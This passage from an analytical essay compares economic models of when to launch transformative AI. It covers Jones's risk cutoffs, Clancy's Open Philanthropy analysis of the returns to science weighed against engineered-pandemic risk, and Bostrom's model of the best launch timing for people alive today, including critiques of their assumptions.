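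These percentages look too high given the value Jones places on life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only about $33,000 per person. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The formula compares spending, measured as a share of ten years' output, with a value of life measured in single years of consumption. Measuring both in single years makes the benefit ten times smaller, and optimal spending in the baseline case falls to zero. If the risk is 5% instead of 1%, the corrected formula gives optimal spending of about 8% of GDP a year.

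Jones's August 2025 slides describe spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion, as straightforward to justify. This more modest conclusion doesn't depend on the model. With roughly 340 million Americans and each life valued at $10 million, that sum is worth spending if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.003 percentage points. It would be surprising if $100 billion of competent safety research couldn't do that.

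If spending can improve safety quickly, there is less need for delay, but Lashkari doubts that safety spending and delay are so separate. Most measures researchers have proposed to reduce AI's dangers would also affect how fast companies develop it. For example, a rule that makes a company test its models for six months adds to safety spending and also causes a six-month delay.

### Who makes the choice

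Jones imagines a single planner who weighs everyone's welfare and whose decision everyone obeys. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, a blogger's extension of his work, assumes that society can make a collective decision about AI, which it calls "a big if!" In SIEPR's 2024 interview *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones says that the entrepreneurs building AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Under his simpler model, a founder with log utility would run an AI for 40 years, while most of the people it endangers would want to stop before the fifth year.

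Countries would also disagree about whether to run the AI. If γ = 2 and the yearly risk from AI is 2%, Americans should never turn it on. People who consume half as much as the average American should run it for about five years and accept a 10% chance of extinction, because extra consumption is worth much more to them. If the poorer country's AI caused extinction, Americans would die too, so either country could impose its choice on the other.

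Jones's formula isn't reliable for people much poorer than Americans. With γ = 2, utility reaches zero at a seventh of American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and the formula counts life below that level as worse than death. Billions of people live on less and plainly want to go on living. The formula works tolerably well for rich countries, but a cutoff for all of humanity would need a different formula.

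Acemoglu and Lensman find that, without regulation, companies adopt a dangerous technology too early because they bear only part of the harm. They may even adopt it in the wrong order, starting in the sectors where it is most profitable and most harmful. A tax on each use, based on the harm it might do, would correct this, but a government would need detailed knowledge of every sector to set it. A simpler rule would let low-risk sectors use the technology freely and make the others wait.

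Taxing uses of the technology would do little about the race to build it. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies in large markets race even when they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. If real companies behave this way, an industry could go well past any of Jones's cutoffs even though no company believed the gamble was worth taking.

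## Open Philanthropy's cost-benefit models of faster science

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) faces a choice similar to that of Jones's hypothetical planner when it decides which grants to make. It funds some work to speed up science and other work to prevent engineered pandemics and disasters caused by AI. If faster science also lets people learn sooner how to make a deadly virus, the science grants could undo the work of the pandemic prevention grants.

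The economist Matt Clancy joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022 to run its programme for improving science. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that he used to think faster science was obviously good, but some of his colleagues were less sure. He describes a grant that improves peer review and so puts science a year ahead after ten years. Suppose that without the grant, cheap genetic engineering that anyone can use would arrive in year ten, along with an AI that could protect people from its misuse. With the grant, the genetic engineering arrives in year nine but the AI still arrives in year ten, leaving people without that protection for a year.

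If Clancy had concluded that faster science was harmful, Open Philanthropy might have moved the money to an unrelated cause, such as farm animal welfare, or to helping scientists choose safer projects, rather than trying to slow science down. It already looks for safer projects in biosecurity and AI. But better peer review or more visas for skilled researchers would speed up all kinds of science, and it is often hard to tell which research is safe. Clancy gives the example of large language models, which became possible because of chips that do many calculations at once and the large amount of text on the web. Video games created the demand for the chips, and people wrote the text for quite different reasons.

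### How the organisation values a dollar

Open Philanthropy compares its grants with giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It assumes log utility, so a dollar is worth ten times as much to someone who earns $5,000. It values a year of healthy life as much as raising 200 people's incomes by 1% for a year, which comes to $100,000 in these units. That is two years' income at $50,000, whereas Jones's figure for a year of life is about six years' consumption.

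Research does well by this standard even without counting its effects on health. In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, Berger and Oehlsen, two of the organisation's leaders, cite an estimate by the economists Ben Jones and Larry Summers that each dollar spent on research and development returns about $14 to society. They add that Clancy and his colleague Tom Davidson found larger returns when they also counted the benefits of ideas spreading to other countries.

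In *Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, Davidson (2022) asked whether a philanthropist should try to speed up growth. He assumed that returns to research stay at their historical rate but that population growth stagnates, so productivity eventually stops growing too. He also considered the possibility that research would bring forward a technology, such as advanced AI, that made further research much faster, which could greatly increase the returns. But Open Philanthropy says it sees a stronger case in that scenario for reducing the technology's long-term risks than for hurrying its arrival, so Davidson's estimate isn't an argument for faster AI.

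### A year without science

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, adds the dangers of technology. He compares a world where science continues as normal with one where it stops for a year and then resumes. During the pause, companies keep developing products from existing science, so at first nobody would notice the difference.

Scientific discoveries take about 20 years to turn into technology in rich countries, and Clancy estimates that the technology takes another 54 years to reach the average person in the world. He therefore puts all the losses from the pause 74 years in the future. They are of two kinds:

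- **Income.** American income per person grows by about 2% a year, and roughly half of that comes from better technology. Clancy assumes that without science, technological progress would be a quarter slower for a year. Everyone would then be 0.25% poorer in every later year, or $125 a year for someone on $50,000.
- **Health.** Life expectancy worldwide has been rising by about four months a year. Clancy attributes 56% of this to science, directly or through higher incomes, so the pause would shorten lives by about ten weeks.

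These shares are partly guesswork. In 2018 about 26% of American patents cited a scientific paper, and over a longer period about 61% had at least an indirect link to one. But an inventor may cite a paper without needing it. Clancy would be surprised if the true benefits were less than half or more than twice his figures.

Pausing science for a year also has an advantage, because it delays the start of a more dangerous period by a year. Clancy assumes that biologists will at some point discover enough for small groups to engineer pandemics. He calls the period after that the time of perils, a term he applies only to biology, and everyone's yearly chance of dying goes up when it starts.

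Clancy discounts the future by 2% per year because he assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer help predict the effects of science. He does not discount it because he thinks future people matter less. The arrival of transformative AI accounts for 1.6 percentage points of that 2% chance, and the rest covers extinction from other causes and major breaks in economic growth.

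A high discount rate favours the pause here, although people usually use one to argue for getting benefits sooner. A harm 15 years away, when Clancy expects the time of perils to begin, keeps 74% of its weight, while a benefit 74 years away keeps only 22%. At the 0.2% rate Davidson used, the benefit would keep 86%.

### From pandemic forecasts to a death rate

Clancy takes his estimates of the danger from the 2022 tournament described earlier. Its participants estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. He uses the median forecasts of the superforecasters and of up to 14 biosecurity experts.

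Clancy first adjusts for the possibility that something else transforms the world before a pandemic happens. Someone who expects AI to remake the world by 2060 might give a low chance of a pandemic by 2100 while thinking that each year before 2060 is dangerous. He then looks for a yearly risk that starts low, jumps once, and adds up to the forecasts for 2030 and 2050. The forecasts don't include a date for the jump, so he chose 2038 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the experts, because much later dates would require an implausibly large jump.

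| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic by 2100, as forecast | 4% | 10.25% |
| The same, if nothing else transforms the world | 4.2% | 14.6% |
| Yearly chance before the time of perils | 0.04% | 0.18% |
| Yearly chance during it | 0.08% | 0.58% |
| Added yearly chance that a person dies | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Yearly chance of extinction during it | 0.00016% | 0.023% |

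To turn pandemics into deaths, Clancy assumes that one killing between 1% and 10% of people kills 2% on average, and that a larger one short of extinction kills 20%. For the experts, a person's yearly chance of dying during the time of perils is then

(0.49% × 2%) + (0.067% × 20%) + (0.023% × 100%) ≈ 0.046%

Subtracting the 0.0075% that people already face from the 0.046% gives the 0.0385% in the table. Half of the 0.046% comes from the last term, the chance that everybody dies.

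Clancy puts excess deaths from Covid-19 in 2021 at about 0.1% of the world's population. The superforecasters' figure is like one extra year of such deaths every 48 years, and the experts' figure is like one every two and a half years.

The forecasts are weak evidence that a time of perils is coming. Clancy notes that most of the changes in forecast risk over time are much smaller than the uncertainty in the medians. Both groups also expected the risk to fall after 2050, the experts by almost 70%. Clancy's model instead keeps the risk constant after 2050, which makes science look slightly worse.

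### A parent's choice

Clancy illustrates the trade-off with a parent whose child will be born just as the time of perils begins. The parent can't prevent the danger but can slow science enough to put it off for a year. She cares about her child and her future grandchild.

With the experts' figure, one more year of danger gives the child a 0.0385% chance of dying. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the parent risks two lives and the expected loss is 0.077% of a lifetime.

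Because the benefits of science arrive late, only the grandchild gets them. Open Philanthropy's scale values a year of life at 2, and 0.25% more income adds 0.0025 to that, so the extra income improves the grandchild's life by 0.125%. Longer life adds another 0.26%. The total gain of about 0.39% is five times the expected loss, and would be about 90 times the loss using the superforecasters' figure. The parent should therefore let science continue unless the added danger exceeds about 0.19% a year.

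Jones's higher value of life makes little difference. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption instead of two, the income gain shrinks to 0.04% and the break-even danger falls only to about 0.15%.

### The results without extinction

Clancy's full models add up the effects on everyone, now and in the future, and divide the total by the $357 billion a year that the world spends on science. The results are in Open Philanthropy's units, so a return of 48 means that a dollar spent on science does as much good as giving a dollar each to 48 people who earn $50,000 a year.

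| | No time of perils | Superforecasters | Experts | Break-even added death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 331 | 326 | 239 | 0.15% a year |
| More realistic model of health | 69 | 68 | 48 | 0.13% a year |

The simple model gives returns about five times as high as the more realistic model because lower mortality makes its population grow faster forever, a problem that Jones's model shares. Clancy prefers the more realistic model, in which births are fixed at 130 million a year and gains in health get harder to make.

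The two models produce nearly the same estimate of how dangerous biology would have to be for a pause to be worthwhile. In the more realistic model, the break-even death rate is more than three times the experts' figure and about 60 times the superforecasters'. That rate is equivalent to a pandemic killing 1% of humanity every seven or eight years.

An organisation looking for the best use of its money can do better than a return of 60 or 70 if its grants make other people's spending more productive. In Clancy's hypothetical example, $1 billion a year makes science 10% more effective. That would be like adding $36 billion to what the world spends on science, which would be worth $2.5 trillion at a return of 70.

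### The results with extinction

So far the models treat extinction as a very large number of ordinary deaths and leave out the future humanity might have had after the present era. Clancy measures that future in years of the world's current wellbeing, so a future worth 100 years is as valuable as 100 more years with today's population, incomes and health. Each year lived by people ten times richer counts as about 2.2 of today's.

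Converting his returns into the same unit makes the comparison simple. In the more realistic model, a year of science is worth about 11 days of the world's current wellbeing on the superforecasters' figures and about eight days on the experts'. The pause avoids one year's extinction risk, so it is worthwhile if

yearly extinction risk × value of the future > value of a year of science

Eight days is 0.021 of a year. Dividing this by the experts' extinction risk of 0.023% gives roughly 95 years. If the future is worth more than that, the pause is better. On the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth about 19,000 years. (The simple model gives about 470 and 91,000 years, because it finds larger benefits from science.)

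Solving the formula for extinction risk gives the break-even level, the lowest annual risk that would justify the pause. That risk is about 0.02% if the future is worth 100 years, about 0.003% if it is worth 1,000 years, and one in 33 million if it is worth a million years.

With Davidson's discount rate of 0.2% a year and income growth of 1%, the future is worth about 1,750 years. That is well above the experts' threshold but well below the superforecasters', so two readers who agree about ethics could reach opposite conclusions if they trust different forecasts. Someone who accepts Bostrom's view that civilisation might last a billion years would choose the pause on either set of forecasts.

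Clancy means the extinction term to cover collapses from which civilisation never recovers, but he takes its value from a question about pathogens that leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. A pandemic that killed 90% of humanity and permanently ended industrial civilisation wouldn't count toward that question, so his figures may be too low for the broader term.

### Which forecasters to trust

Clancy thinks there is about a 75% chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. One of his reasons is that some participants seem to have been pessimistic about everything. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that an unrelated natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. He suspects that pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe, and that superforecasters get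 corrected when they are too optimistic.

He also cites a 2014 study in which specialists estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and apparently there was one. This is a very small test, and it covers ordinary attacks rather than ones that could end civilisation.

If the experts are right about the danger, Clancy sees a 50% chance that scientists have already made the necessary discoveries and a pause would come too late. He then sees a 50% chance that faster science would help people escape the danger sooner. Multiplying the 25% chance that the experts are right by 50% and 50% again leaves about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction.

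Clancy acknowledges that even a 6% chance of a very large loss can decide whether a pause is better. He chooses not to calculate the expected value because he distrusts models this far from experience. Multiplying the experts' risk by his 6% gives about 0.0014% a year, and at that risk the pause would be better if the future were worth more than roughly 2,000 years. However, this calculation ignores the cases where faster science makes people safer. If faster science lowers the risk in those cases by as much as it raises it in others, the two effects cancel out, and nobody has good estimates of either.

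Berger and Oehlsen are less comfortable than Clancy with leaving extinction aside. They write that there is "no principled reason to set aside tail risks", even when these are hard to forecast. They report that the organisation's biosecurity team thinks the tournament's forecasts badly underestimate the danger in the coming decades. They find this view unusually plausible, partly because of evidence since 2022. They don't name the evidence, but AI's early success in the 2025 virology tests supports the team's view. Clancy's 75% confidence in the superforecasters now looks too high.

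### When postponing a danger helps

In Clancy's main model, a pause delays the start of the time of perils by a year but not its end, which comes when something outside ordinary science, such as transformative AI, changes the world. The pause therefore shortens the time of perils by a year.

If the danger began in 2038 and an AI ended it in 2060, the total extinction risk over those 22 years would be about 0.5% at the experts' rate of 0.023% a year. If the danger began a year later and still ended in 2060, the total would fall by 0.023 percentage points.

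If the danger has already begun, a pause can't postpone it, so people lose a year of better medicine and higher incomes and get nothing in return. Clancy finds that science is then worth having at any level of danger short of certain death. The same is true if biologists have already published the knowledge an attacker needs to make a weapon, and the attacker lacks only better AI.

A pause in science can also delay the end of the dangerous period. If ordinary science would eventually find a defence, a one-year pause moves the start of the period from 2038 to 2039 and the end from 2060 to 2061, so humanity still spends 22 years in danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed depends on the same point.

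Preparing during a one-year delay can do more good than the delay itself. If people spend the year improving vaccines and screening orders for synthetic DNA, and this lowers the yearly risk by 10%, the total risk over 22 years falls by 0.05 percentage points, more than twice the reduction from the delay alone.

Clancy makes a similar calculation for reforms that bring the danger forward by a year but make it milder. In his model, the dangerous period lasts 50 years on average, so one extra year adds about 2% to it, and the reforms must cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2% to offset this. He estimates that a normal year of science lowers ordinary mortality by only about 0.26%. If it reduced the risk from engineered pandemics by no more than that, the added risk from the earlier start would outweigh the extra safety.

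A pause before any disaster might pass without much preparation unless governments paid for it. American funding for research on infectious disease rose sharply in response to AIDS, and again in the 2000s when officials feared bioterrorism. After May 2020, about one new scientific paper in twenty concerned Covid-19. Clancy takes this as a sign that scientists would respond quickly to engineered pandemics. But except for the bioterrorism money, these responses came after people had started dying.

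### What carries over to AI

Clancy's model is about people misusing biology. He left out the risk of AI escaping human control because AI companies, not universities, drive progress in AI, and grants to improve academic science have little effect on those companies. AI appears in his model mainly as one of the things that could end the present era.

A pause has the opposite effect if governments stop AI instead of science. In his opening example, AI rescues humanity from engineered pandemics. If AI development stops for ten years while biological research continues, the danger begins on schedule and lasts ten years longer. Those extra years would add about 0.23 percentage points of extinction risk on the experts' figures and 0.0016 points on the superforecasters'. Both are much smaller than the five points of launch risk that waiting removed in the ten-year example. But if amateurs need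 AI to make a virus, pausing AI would delay the danger too.

The dangers in Clancy's model accumulate for as long as people live with the technology, so a later start means fewer dangerous years, but humanity faces launch risk only once. For AI takeover, delay therefore improves humanity's chance of long-run survival only by allowing time to prepare, although people would live a little longer before any disaster.

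The method of comparing days of life lost with the value of the future still applies to AI. In the earlier example where a successful AI halves the number of deaths, a year's delay meant losing between two weeks and three months of life per living person, depending on how much longer each patient would have lived. If the future is worth 1,000 years of life per living person, delaying is worthwhile if each year of delay lowers extinction risk by more than 0.004 to 0.025 percentage points. This is close to the exchange rates of 0.002% and 0.01% that Greenblatt and Habryka suggested, though they reached them by quite different methods.

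Clancy's estimates of the benefits apply to AI only if it is a fairly ordinary technology. He told 80,000 Hours that he has some doubts about AI transforming the world suddenly, and the interviewer introduced him as sceptical that it will cause explosive economic growth. If he is right, the gains from AI might take decades to reach most people, as past technologies did, and the loss from a year's delay would be something like the 11 days in his model. AI would also be less likely to end the danger from engineered viruses all at once.

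If AI does cause explosive growth, his model can't measure what people would lose by waiting for it. He gives explosive growth as one example of a change after which past trends stop applying, and he assumes that whatever follows such a change is worth the same however late it comes. Jones's models, which assume 10% growth or infinite consumption, are better suited to measuring that loss.

### How the organisation divides its money

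Clancy recommends treating faster science and protection against its dangers as separate goals, without worrying much about how they affect each other. He compares this with climate policy, where a government can cut taxes to encourage growth and subsidise clean energy to reduce emissions, so it needn't slow the whole economy.

According to Berger and Oehlsen, Open Philanthropy devotes about 20% of its grants for improving science to work that should also reduce biological risk, and believes this makes the grants as a whole good for biosecurity. For that to be true, a dollar of the protective work must, on average, lower the risk at least four times as much as a dollar of the other grants raises it. This is plausible if most improvements to science have only a slight and distant effect on bioweapons, but Berger and Oehlsen don't publish a calculation.

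The organisation puts most of its AI funding into safety, although Berger and Oehlsen expect the most likely outcome of AI progress to be good, and probably very good. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to make AI more capable, but much weaker ones to prevent disasters that would mostly harm other people, so a small funder can achieve more on safety. This argument concerns how to spend the next dollar, and someone who wanted transformative AI as early as possible could accept it.

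Berger and Oehlsen also think that neglecting safety can itself cause delay. Their example is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which set off a public backlash. American regulators approved no new nuclear plants for about 30 years afterwards, although nuclear power is among the safest sources of energy. If a serious but survivable AI accident provoked a similar reaction, companies that had rushed to launch could delay AI's benefits for longer than a planned ten-year pause would.

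## Bostrom's model of timing for people alive today

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom looks for the launch date that gives people alive today the most expected years of life. He accounts for ordinary deaths, which Binder's rule ignores, and compares different launch dates, whereas Jones's cutoffs mostly compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom leaves out future generations and what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

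### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If it works, he assumes that everyone gets the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and can expect to live another 1,400 years. With a launch risk of q, launching gives people more years on average if

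(1 − q) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any launch risk below 97%. If life after success were also twice as good, the cutoff would be 98.6%.

The cutoff is much lower if superintelligence extends life only modestly. Bostrom also considers a superintelligence that leaves ageing mostly unsolved and gives people 60 more years of life instead of 40, which lowers the cutoff to 33%. If it added only ten years, the cutoff would be 20%. The expert panel expects Americans to live ten years longer by 2100 under rapid AI progress than under slow progress.

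The test also assumes that everyone gets the treatments. If only a tenth of humanity got them, average remaining life would be 176 years and the cutoff would be 77%, but the other nine-tenths would be risking their lives with no benefit to themselves.

In one version of the paper, Bostrom says it is "clear" that people alive today have a higher life expectancy if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the version he posted on LessWrong, he says this is only "plausible". The weaker word is better, because comparing launching superintelligence with never launching it can't show that launching soon is better than launching later.

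### The timing rule

To choose a launch date, we need the yearly death rate before launch (m0), the yearly death rate after a successful launch (m1), and the proportional rate at which launch risk falls each year (k). A person who survives the launch can expect to live 1 ÷ m1 more years.

Waiting one more year gives people a year of ordinary life and a safer launch, but some of them die before it happens. Measured in years of life per person:

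gain from waiting = 1 + (k × q ÷ m1)

loss from waiting = m0 × (1 − q) ÷ m1

The best time to launch is when the two are equal. Solving for q gives the risk cutoff:

q = (m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + k)

Bostrom sets m0 at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and m1 at 1/1,400. If launch risk falls by 10% a year, the cutoff is about 19%. At that risk, another year of safety work adds about 27 years to the average person's life expectancy and the year of waiting adds one, but the chance of dying before the launch reduces it by 28.

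This rule closely resembles Binder's, q = λ ÷ (λ + k), where λ is the background risk to humanity, but it uses personal mortality in place of λ. The extra m1 appears because the years people spend waiting are worth something to them, while Binder gives those years no value. If life after success were endless, m1 would be zero and the two rules would have the same form.

Assuming that success would bring a billion years of life instead of 1,400 would raise the cutoff only from 18.6% to 19.2%. One reader had complained that 1,400 years was arbitrary, and that a million or a billion years would have made immediate launch the best choice in all but extreme cases. Assuming a much shorter life changes the cutoff more. If success meant living 60 more years instead of 40, the cutoff would be about 6%.

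The table gives some of Bostrom's best waiting times, along with the cutoff that his formula implies for each rate of safety progress.

| Launch risk falls by | Risk cutoff | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 69% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% a year | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% a year | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
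| 90% a year | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% a year | 0.5% | 6 months | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. When progress is slow, a year of waiting reduces the risk so little that the cutoff for launching is high, and most starting risks are already below it. When progress is fast, the cutoff is low, but the risk falls to it within a year or two. Waits are longest at intermediate rates of progress. If the risk starts at 50%, the formula gives a maximum wait of about nine and a half years, when launch risk falls by roughly 8% a year. From the same starting risk, launching at once is best under the formula if the risk falls by less than about 2.3% a year.

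(One number in the published table is wrong. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year it has 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4, as a reader pointed out.)

The same reader worried that the launch would never come, because people advised to wait three years could ask again a year later, when the average person would still have 40 years left, and get the same answer. But launch risk will be lower by then, and the rule is to launch once it falls to a set level. With steady progress, the remaining wait therefore gets a year shorter each year.

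### The death rate is too high

Bostrom assumes a death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. The actual number is about 62 million, or 0.76% of the world's population. With 0.76% in the formula and everything else the same, the cutoff falls from 19% to about 6%.

But a constant rate of 0.76% would give the average person another 132 years without AI, which is also wrong. Real death rates are low in youth and rise steeply with age, so no constant rate can match both the number of people dying now and the average number of years people have left.

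Remaining life expectancy matters when comparing a launch with never launching, because without a launch people would live out their natural lives. Only the deaths during the coming year matter when deciding whether to delay a launch by a year. The timing rule still works if death rates change, as long as m0 is the current death rate among the surviving members of today's population. That rate is about 0.76% now and will rise as they grow older.

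| Yearly death rate before launch | Risk cutoff | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom) | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 0.76% throughout | 6% | 11 years | 20 years |
| 0.76%, rising to 1% in ten years and at the same pace after that | 8 to 9% | 9 years | 16 years |

The last row is only an illustration. A proper model would need the population and death rate at each age, and would have to account for people aging during the wait. It would also need a forecast of ordinary medical progress and a decision about whether to count children born during the wait. Even so, the illustration suggests that the waits in the basic model are much too short, especially at moderate risks. At a starting risk of 20%, the wait grows from less than a year to most of a decade.

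In the comments, Bostrom adds that living people also face disasters that humanity would survive, such as a big nuclear war. These should raise the death rate, but probably not by much. The expert panel's forecasts imply about a 5% chance by 2100 that something other than AI kills more than a tenth of humanity. If such a disaster killed a fifth of all people on average, that chance would add about 0.01% a year to each person's risk of death.

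### Impatience, better lives and longer lives

Bostrom then makes the people in his model more realistic, one feature at a time. The table shows the results when launch risk falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. The waits are his figures, and the cutoffs follow from his formulas.

| Version | Cutoff if now or never | Wait if risk starts at 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
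| Basic model | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Curved value of life-years (γ = 0.26) | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

**Discounting** means valuing a year of life less the later it comes. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years a person could expect after a successful launch are worth about 33 years today, while the ordinary 40 years are worth 18. Success then less than doubles the value of a person's remaining life, compared with a 35-fold increase without discounting, so people have less reason to risk a launch. If the risk is 50% and safety never improves, launching immediately is best for them without discounting, but never launching is best at the 3% rate.

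A higher **quality of life** after success has the opposite effect, but only up to a point. People can enjoy that life only if they survive the launch, so waiting to lower the risk can still be worthwhile. With the 3% discount rate and 10% safety progress, the cutoff can't rise above 34% even for an infinitely good future. If the risk starts at 50%, people should still wait about three and a half years.

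The effect of discounting also reverses if life after success is sufficiently better than life now. If it is no better, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5 (again starting from a 50% risk). If it is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

Once the model includes a discount rate, impatience and mortality enter the formula in the same way, as annual rates of 3% and 2.5%. With the actual death rate of 0.76%, impatience counts for about four times as much as death. The cutoff in the third row's version would then be about 16% instead of 25%, and most of the remaining reason to hurry would be that people want a better life soon, which sounds less urgent than preventing 170,000 deaths a day.

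**Curvature** means that an extra ten years is worth more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. As Bostrom notes, few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He sets the curvature parameter, γ, to 0.26, in the middle of the range of health economists' estimates. At that value, living 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much, so curvature alone would lower the 97% cutoff only to 93%.

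A γ of 0.26 still implies a fairly high tolerance for risk. Someone with 40 years left would turn down the coin flip for 80 years but accept it for anything over 102. The estimates also come from people's attitudes to lifespans of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether they apply to centuries. Bostrom tries values from 0.15 to 0.35, and with a starting risk of 50%, the wait changes by only about a year. His formula doesn't work for a γ of 1 or more, because immediate death would then be infinitely bad and people would refuse any gamble that risked it.

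Even the last version, the most cautious about gambling for longer life, has people launching at a risk of about one in five.

### Reaching AGI quickly, then pausing

So far, safety has improved at a steady pace and people could launch whenever they liked. Bostrom next separates the time before AGI exists from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the real system and use it to help them, then slow down as they run out of easy problems. In his main example the pause has four stages:

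| Stage after AGI exists | Length | Launch risk falls by | What remains of a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First burst | 3.6 months | 70% a year | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% a year | 26% |
| Moderate progress | 5 years | 5% a year | 20% |
| Slow progress | no end | 2% a year | – |

If AGI existed today, the best pause would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. If AGI took another ten years, with launch risk falling 5% a year in the meantime, the best pause would be 1.3 years for any starting risk from 50% to 99%.

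The best pauses in these results repeatedly end exactly when one stage ends and the next begins, which makes sense because people should stop waiting when progress slows. So the length of the pause depends mostly on the assumed length of the stages. Bostrom gives good reasons to expect a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns, but no evidence that the productive period lasts 16 months. If it lasted five years, the best pause could be much longer.

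Bostrom then extends the model so that people can also choose how fast to build AGI. Suppose AGI would normally take ten years to build and the launch risk today is 50%. The best plan is then to have AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%. Taking the full ten years and then making the same pause would lower the risk to 16%, but more people would die before the launch and everyone would wait longer for a better life. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" to sum up the advice to build AGI quickly and then pause before launching it.

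The advice to pause just before deployment rests on fewer assumptions than the advice to hurry to that point. A pause is valuable whenever researchers learn much more from the real system than from its predecessors. Hurrying also requires that people lose a lot by waiting for AGI and that rushing does no damage. In the model, rushing loses only the steady 5% a year of safety progress, and the later burst of progress is just as productive however hastily people built the system.

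This result also depends on the high death rate. If we use 0.76% instead of 2.5%, remove the discounting and value every year of life equally, taking the full ten years comes out 2 or 3% better than hurrying. If we then restore the 3% discount rate, hurrying comes out about 4% better. So the first half of the slogan depends on discounting or on an inflated death rate, and even then the margin is small.

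Bostrom thinks a small change in the pause would probably matter more than a small change in the arrival date of AGI. He also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because real pauses can have the side effects described earlier.

The best pause would be shorter if AI just short of AGI made the world dangerous enough to double the death rate, and longer if longevity research lowered the death rate.

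### Testing before launch

In the last version of the model, people don't know how dangerous the system is. They consider it equally likely that its launch risk when AGI first exists is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. They test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and update their beliefs after every pass or failure. Bostrom works backwards from the end of the period to find when they should launch, given the test results so far.

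If AGI exists today and progress follows the four stages above, testing leads to a launch after 1.4 years on average for a system whose true initial risk is 1%, and after 8.9 years for one whose true initial risk is 99%. A fixed launch date would impose the same wait on both. Overall, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%.

In a second case, where launch risk falls by 10% a year in the third stage, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are still better off, because they no longer hold back systems that keep passing the tests. The overall gain is about 3% in both cases. It is small because the tests are few and crude. Bostrom points out that real tests could also help researchers learn what to fix. The gain would disappear if a company launched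 regardless of the results.

### Old people, poor people and children

The best date for the average person isn't the best date for everyone. With launch risk falling 10% a year, someone who has a 3% yearly chance of dying has a cutoff of about 22%. A healthy 20-year-old has a cutoff of zero this year, since success would only give her the death rate she already has. (If it also made her life much better, she would accept some risk.)

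Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off (prioritarianism) would favour an earlier launch. People who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and the old and sick may not live to see a later launch. According to Bostrom, people in poor countries also have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

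Old people are less clearly badly off, because they have few years left but have already had many. Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived longer gives them a weaker claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a treatment, when only one dose is available. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because he has lived less.

Bostrom also considers the view that a life is like a cup, full at about 70 years, after which more time adds little. This view would favour launching much later, because the old would have little to gain and the young would risk dying before their lives were full. He replies that extra years seem unattractive mainly because old age now brings pain, illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would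 give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it provides little evidence of how much anyone would value living for many centuries.

Another weakness of the prioritarian argument is that it judges who is badly off before the launch. If the launch fails, the worst-off people in history will include every child it kills, most of whom would otherwise have lived for decades. Someone who gives extra weight to those whose lives turn out shortest therefore has a reason to be more cautious, and that reason might outweigh the claims of the old.

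People also care about their relatives. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

### People who care about posterity

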